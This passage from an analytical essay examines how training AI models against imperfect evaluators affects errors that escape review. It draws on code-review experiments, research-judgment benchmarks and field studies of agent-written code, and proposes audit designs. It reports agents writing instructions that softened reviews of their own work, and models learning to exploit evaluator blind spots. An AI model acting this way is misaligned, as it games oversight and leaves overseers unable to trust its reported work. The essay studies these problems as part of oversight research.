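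Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini detected the swap in all five runs, while Claude missed it and stated each time that the wrong values were the official rule. Using a different model family thus helped with one rule but not the other.

The experiment is very small, and Zietsman planted the bugs to test the idea, so the rates can't be applied to ordinary code. In an earlier test with textbook programming mistakes, Claude caught all five every time. An accident in another run may be more useful. Comments in the code stated the specialist rules, so the reviewer could check the code against them, and Zietsman had to remove them. A company can often remove this kind of blind spot by writing the rule down, if somebody knows it is missing.

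Shared blind spots also affect the tests added after an error is discovered late. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which the mistakes of AI-written checks clustered tightly, while human programmers' errors varied widely. The AI-written checks concentrated on the kinds of mistake AI models make and neglected the wider range that people make. If AI writes the new tests, they may therefore cover fewer kinds of error than their number suggests.

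Mixing models does help when the method uses their differences. In work by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, which Zietsman also summarizes, several models wrote programs, and choosing the most popular program tended to select a shared mistake. Selecting for diversity recovered up to 95% of the gain that fully independent models would have given.

### Judging research

All these examples assume that somebody eventually learns which outputs were wrong. In some research, that may take many years or never happen.

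*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge proposals for AI safety research. No answer key exists, so it used the preferences of experienced researchers. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After they discussed their differences in pairs, they agreed on 68% of the judgments they felt strongly about. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and the estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

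The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, including those of some models that lead on other tests. When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026, two newer models also scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results show no sign of progress, but with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points, so they don't show that models are getting worse either.

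Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question. If this causes their errors, developers may be able to correct it. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

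The human results give the objection more support. People became more consistent evaluators after a conversation, with no new technology, and some of their disagreements had arisen only because one of them had misread a proposal. But the benchmark reaches 77% partly because it leaves out pairs where people were unsure or gave similar scores, and a bad proposal may be most likely to be accepted in those cases. Checking whether experts agree also won't reveal a mistake they all make.

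Experiments can settle some other research questions fairly quickly, so "research" is too broad a category for deciding whether evaluators keep pace. It matters more whether people see the actual result soon enough to learn from it.

Evaluators probably have the best chance of gaining on models in areas where each error found can become a permanent test. A test that checks whether a compiler rejects calls with too many arguments stays just as reliable when models become more persuasive, and developers can keep adding tests. An AI judge, however, can be adequate for one generation of models and poor for the next. In large software projects, most new tests still depend on someone noticing a failure. For research questions that no experiment resolves, neither people nor models get much feedback to learn from.

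### Having a tool and using it in time

Searching released code with a tool finds errors sooner, but it doesn't lower the escape rate, because the evaluator has already accepted those errors. The tool can lower that rate only if people run it before they accept the work and act on the results.

Zietsman says that tens of thousands of engineering teams already use AI code reviewers. But many of these tools see only the code and perhaps its tests, without a precise statement of what the program should do. They can check whether the code is consistent with itself, but may accept a consistent program that does the wrong thing.

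Acting on the reports is harder. The search that found the most known bugs in Paina and colleagues' test produced 8,285 reports. If 85% were valid, as in the overall sample, they would describe about 7,000 real bugs, or fewer if some reports overlap. Maintainers fixed 2,457 bugs in a year and a half. Only about one report in 15 matched a bug that maintainers chose to fix in that time, so someone has to decide which of the others matter.

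AI could do much of the repair work, since agents fix most bugs once they have a clear description. But people would need to review those repairs, and the self-review results show that additional fixes can easily break something else. Human attention for review is already short. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which time spent on code review rose by 441%. According to Zietsman, a study of Google engineers' survey responses found that they spent the time they saved by generating code on auditing it.

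A reviewer that works well on a benchmark can do worse inside a company's own process. In Greenblatt's projects, agents that arranged reviews of their own work sometimes wrote instructions that led to gentler verdicts. Whoever wants the work accepted should therefore not set up the review, whether or not they use an AI agent.

Developers can also put a better reviewer into training. In the rubric experiments, a stronger judge greatly reduced undeserved credit. But the model then trains against that reviewer too, and training doesn't correct the errors the reviewer misses. Developers therefore still need a held-out reviewer to find those errors.

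## What field records show and what data would decide the question

Laboratory studies can count the errors that get past an evaluator, but they seldom last long enough to show when anyone would have noticed them. In software projects, version histories record who changed each line and when, so researchers can often date both a mistake and its repair. Several large studies have used these histories to compare AI-written code with human code.

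The studies provide only indirect evidence on the claim, because they compare AI models with people and not with the same models before training. Most of them also count errors without recording how long they took to surface, which can't be worked out from the count alone. A model that makes only a few errors could still make ones that take years to surface.

### Counting fixes and leftover problems

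Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of AI agents. To see whether AI changes tend to need repair, they looked at files where a person had fixed a bug and checked whether an AI agent had made the previous change. They divided the share of these fixes that came right after an agent's change by the agent's share of all commits (saved changes) in the project. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI changes come just before human fixes as often as chance predicts.

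The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits, its changes would directly precede about 10% of the human fixes.

Ratios this low don't establish that AI makes fewer mistakes, because the measure leaves out the repairs that agents make themselves. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent and only 27.4% from people, while people made 89.1% of the fixes to human changes. If those shares held in the census, AI and human changes with the same number of bugs would produce a ratio of about 0.31 where agents made few of the commits, and 0.39 where they made 30%. The two studies cover different agents, so the shares may well differ.

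Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. They searched commit messages for words such as "fix" and "crash", and traced each apparent fix back to the change that had introduced the bug. They divided each project's period of agent use into quarters, and in every quarter a slightly smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter, and was very small even then (Cramér's V was 0.068, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

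The agents' rate also fell between the second and third quarters. The researchers suggest that models had improved or that reviewers had learned what to look for. But the data end in November 2025, so bugs in the later pull requests had less time to surface, which could produce a decline by itself. Comparing agents with people in the same quarter is fairer because both groups' bugs had about the same amount of time to surface.

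In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each of 302,600 AI commits and found 484,366 new problems. They could follow 464,900 of these to the latest version of each project, where 22.7% were still present.

| Age of the problem | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
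| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain hardly depends on their age, whereas removal at a steady pace would leave the smallest share in the oldest group. Nearly four-fifths of the newest problems were already gone. Perhaps developers remove most such problems quickly and leave the rest indefinitely. But the age groups also come from different projects and models, and a problem counts as resolved even if someone deleted the whole file.

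This is closer to measuring lifetimes, but it measures neglect more than concealment, because any developer who ran the same checkers would have seen these problems at once. About 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it. The study also has no human comparison, so we can't tell whether 22.7% is high.

### The closest comparisons of timing

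Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closest to comparing when errors surface. They followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later fixes to the same files. A simple search found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. Two of the researchers then labeled a sample, and an AI judge read the rest. Only 4.5% turned out to have a fix for a problem the pull request had introduced.

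The researchers found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones, over a period that covered both groups. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

In both groups, about half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. Agents' work therefore contained more errors that had got past review, but those errors surfaced about as quickly as people's. This is evidence against a difference in timing within the first month. It doesn't cover errors that take 200 days to surface, which are the ones the claim is about.

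The extra fixes may also result more from how people review code than from the models. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If people check AI work less carefully before accepting it, more errors will get through, however developers trained the model.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) covers a longer period, tracking lines of code added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but made corrective changes, such as bug fixes, to agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. Review seems to matter here too, since a project's maintenance burden from AI code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of its changes merged without review.

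These results depend heavily on method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied five published designs, including Xia and Miller's, to the same 854,139 lines and found that changing a single choice altered each design's result. Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on how the researchers decided which changes were fixes.

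The choice of statistical method mattered just as much. In 15 of 22 analyses, developers seemed to modify code from the agent Devin sooner than human code. Those analyses treated every line as independent, although one commit can change thousands of lines together. When Rahman and colleagues accounted for this by grouping lines by project, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed the difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

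A line of code may last for years because it is correct or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong, so its lifetime doesn't show how long bugs stay hidden. None of these studies follows AI-made and human-made bugs for a year or more to compare how long they stay hidden.

### Why recorded delays can mislead

Such a comparison would be hard to make today because AI-written code is so young. Xia and Miller began with May 2025 because agents contributed little before then, and code from that month is now about 580 days old. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that security vulnerabilities in shared software packages lasted much longer, averaging from 847 days for Rust to 1,473 days for Ruby. Many slow-surfacing errors in AI code therefore can't have appeared yet.

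Rapid growth makes this worse. Suppose half of a model's bugs surface after 10 days and the other half after 400, so the true average is 205 days. If the amount of code AI writes each day doubles every 100 days, it wrote a sixteenth as much 400 days ago as it does now. Nearly all the bugs that surface today will then be 10 days old, and the average age of all bugs surfacing today will be about 34 days.

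It is also hard to determine when a bug was introduced. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes the usual method, called SZZ, which takes the lines that a fix deleted and finds the commit that last changed them. If that commit only renamed a variable, the method identifies the wrong change and dates the bug too late. If the fix only added code, there are no deleted lines to trace. This matters for the claim because omissions are a typical kind of escaped error. For example, fixing the compiler that never counted a function's arguments might only require adding code.

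The method also depends on identifying which commits are fixes, usually by keyword. In Rahman and colleagues' data, keyword rules agreed poorly with human readers about why developers had made a change (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). AI classifiers reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people. Keyword rules can do better. When Khosravani and Mockus checked theirs on 288 commits, 91% of the commits labeled as fixes were fixes, and the rules found 82% of all fixes.

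Differences in task can also distort the comparison. Among Devin's pull requests with a recognizable label, 45% were new features and 27% were fixes, while among its direct commits 21% were features and 46% were fixes. A comparison of AI code with human code may therefore partly compare new features with fixes, and there is no reason to expect bugs in the two to surface equally fast.

The most awkward distortion is that better oversight can raise the average recorded latency. Suppose a project has 20 bugs. Users find ten of them after 100 days and would find the other ten only after 2,000. While only the first ten are known, the recorded average is 100 days. An AI tool then searches the old code and finds the remaining ten when they are 1,000 days old. The recorded average rises to 550 days, even though the tool halved the time those ten bugs would have stayed hidden. Without the search,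 the average would eventually have reached 1,050 days.

Something similar may already be happening in open-source software. *Open Source, Open Threats?* reports that the average lifespan of vulnerabilities rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days even as the community put more effort into security. More searching could explain part of the rise, but vulnerabilities may also have become harder to find.

People now also use AI to search for bugs. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects in *Copilot or Culprit?*. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and AI increasingly found bugs by reading source code. Because such searches can uncover old bugs, recorded latencies could rise for a while even if new code were getting better.

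Recorded dates can also reflect a backlog. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) measured the time from when a project published a security advisory to when GitHub published its reviewed version. The median was 0.4 days for advisories from January 2026 and 41.4 days for those from September. A researcher who took the review date as the date of discovery would add about six weeks to a typical September bug, and would mistake a longer review queue for bugs becoming harder to find.

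### Audits of accepted work

A better test would begin with a list of errors that doesn't depend on who happened to notice them. Researchers could give a model the same tasks before and after training it against an evaluator. They would run one frozen copy of that evaluator on all the outputs, then thoroughly audit a random sample of those it accepted, with specialists, new tests and no tight time limit.

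The sample has to be random because users mostly report errors in the parts they use. Auditors would also need to check some rejected outputs, because evaluators also reject correct work and the escape rate depends on how many real errors they caught.

The audit would show what share of accepted outputs contain an error. Researchers would have to convert that share to escaped errors per task, because it can fall even as errors per task rise.

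Auditors would have to examine about 1,500 accepted outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 5% to 3%. At four hours per output, the audit would take 12,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. That is expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

To measure latency, the researchers could seal the list of errors while other people used the outputs, then check which errors had surfaced after one month, six months, one year and two years. The last checks matter because faulty code can easily sit unchanged for more than a year, as it did in Lieret and colleagues' data. Checking every output at the same ages also avoids comparing old work with new. Researchers could not responsibly leave a dangerous fault in a live system, so they would need to use low-risk software or isolated copies.

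An existing experiment shows how the second stage might work. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) summarizes a preregistered study with 151 professional developers, in which independent developers later built on code written with or without AI help. The study found no significant difference in how maintainable the code was. It measured how well people could develop the code further but did not measure how long errors stayed hidden. Adding a sealed list of errors to the same setup could show how soon people run into each one.

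### Training runs that differ only in the evaluator

An audit before and after training can show whether escaped errors rose or fell, but not whether the evaluator's weakness was responsible. To test that, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, and vary only the evaluator. Stolze and Strässle's interviews suggest that short programs aren't enough, because developers complained of AI code that worked but fitted poorly with the rest of the system, which a small programming exercise can't reveal. Zhang's preregistered trial with weak and hardened tests would be a good design to extend to larger models, longer tasks and AI judges.

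A hidden check, stronger than any of the evaluators and with access to information they lack, would then find the errors in every model's work. The researchers would also have to run the weak evaluator on all the outputs, including those of the model trained against the strong one. If they judged each model by its own evaluator, both the model and the definition of an escaped error would change between comparisons.

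The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Training | Errors per 100 tasks | Errors the weak evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 |
| Against the strong evaluator | 15 | 6 |
| Against the weak evaluator | 20 | 15 |

Here, training against the weak evaluator halves the number of errors but raises the number of escaped errors from 12 to 15, which supports the rate claim. The same amount of training against the strong evaluator cuts escaped errors to 6, so training alone doesn't explain the increase.

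If the last number in the table were 6 instead of 15, escaped errors would have fallen from 12 of 40 to 6 of 20. They would still be 30% of all errors, so both the rate claim and the composition claim would be false for that evaluator. If the number were 10, the result would refute the rate claim but support the composition claim, because half of the remaining errors would escape.

To help explain such a result, researchers could train another copy against an evaluator with the same Youden's index as the weak one but purely random mistakes. If escaped errors rose only with the weak evaluator, the model had probably learned to exploit that evaluator's blind spots. Researchers would need to repeat each run several times and take measurements regularly, because accuracy can improve early in training and decline later.

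### Following every change for equally long

Field records would be more useful if researchers applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It can include cases in which the event being studied hasn't happened yet. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses it to study how long publicly disclosed vulnerabilities remain unresolved in software projects. To study hidden errors, researchers would start the clock when someone accepts a change and stop it when someone discovers an error in it. A change with no known error after 100 days would count as having lasted at least 100 days, not as free of errors.

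Researchers also need to track AI and human changes for the same length of time, long enough to tell whether the AI changes contain more errors or people just find them sooner. Suppose people have found errors in 4% of AI changes and 2% of human changes after 30 days. The AI changes may contain twice as many errors, or the same number, found sooner. If both groups reach 8% after two years, the AI errors surfaced sooner. If AI changes reach 16% and human changes 8%, the AI made more errors and people found them just as quickly.

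Researchers should compare changes of similar difficulty, from the same project and with similar amounts of review. *Will It Survive?* (2026) already compares AI-written lines of code with human-written lines in the same repository, and gives every pull request equal weight so that a few very large ones don't dominate the result. To test the claim, though, researchers would have to compare versions of a model that differ in training. Projects rarely record the exact model version, and only the models' developers know how the training differed.

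Some errors disappear undiscovered because a programmer rewrites or deletes the faulty code for another reason. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) found that half of all lines are deleted within three years. It also describes how a line looks too durable when an analysis keeps counting it as at risk after someone has rewritten it, since the line can no longer be removed. An analysis of hidden errors would have the same problem if it kept counting a bug as discoverable after the bug was gone. It should record discovery and accidental removal as separate outcomes.

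### Estimating the errors nobody found

Even a thorough audit can miss errors, but two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's 40. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, there are 60 in total. Together the two reviewers have found 50, so they have missed 10.

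The estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of errors both found, here 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the reviewers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70, which would leave between none and about 20 still hidden.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first one missed as one the first one found. This assumption fails if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, 40 of which neither reviewer can detect. If the reviewers find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common, the calculation gives an estimate of 10 remaining errors when there are actually 50.

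AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and in Paina and colleagues' test, different agents also found a fairly similar mix of bug types. An estimate of the number of errors based on two agents' findings would therefore tend to be too low.

Comparing an agent's finds with those of a project's maintainers may give an estimate of the total number of bugs that is too high, because the two look for different things and so find few of the same bugs. The best run in that study produced about 7,000 valid reports and found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Treating the agent and the maintainers as two reviewers gives an estimate of 7,000 / 0.208, or about 34,000 bugs in 20 projects. Researchers could calculate both kinds of estimate and compare them.

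Training makes shared blind spots a bigger problem. If a model trains against a judge that resembles the reviewers, it learns to avoid the errors they can see. The estimate of hidden errors would then fall even if their true number rose, and the result would wrongly favor the critics. At least one reviewer should therefore have information that the training evaluator lacked, such as user reports or the results of running the software for a year. Errors found later also provide a check on the estimate. If the reviewers estimate that 10 errors remain and users find 25 over the next two years, the estimate was too low.

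### What each view predicts

The table below compares models on the same tasks and, except in the row about better evaluators, with the same evaluator. The late share is the share of errors that escape, and the late rate is the number of escaped errors per task. Testing the total claim also requires measuring how much work people delegate. The claim would be false if the late rate fell enough to more than offset the extra work.

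| View | Late share | Late rate | Average latency | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition claim | Rises | No prediction | Rises | Escaped errors fall at least as fast as caught ones |
| Rate claim | Usually rises | Rises | Usually rises | Training leaves the same number of escaped errors per task, or fewer |
| Objection: more capable models make fewer errors of every kind | No firm prediction | Falls | No firm prediction | A more capable model leaves as many escaped errors per task, or more |
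| Objection: caught and missed errors share causes | Stays about the same | Falls | Stays about the same | Caught errors fall, but escaped errors stay level or rise |
| Objection: evaluators improve too | Stays level or falls | Falls | Falls for new errors, though searches of old code may raise the recorded figure | The new evaluator misses a larger share of the new model's errors than the old evaluator missed of the old model's |
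| Objection: feedback training raises accuracy on net | No firm prediction | Falls if the gain is large enough | No firm prediction | The evaluator's scores rise, but a hidden check finds as many errors as before |
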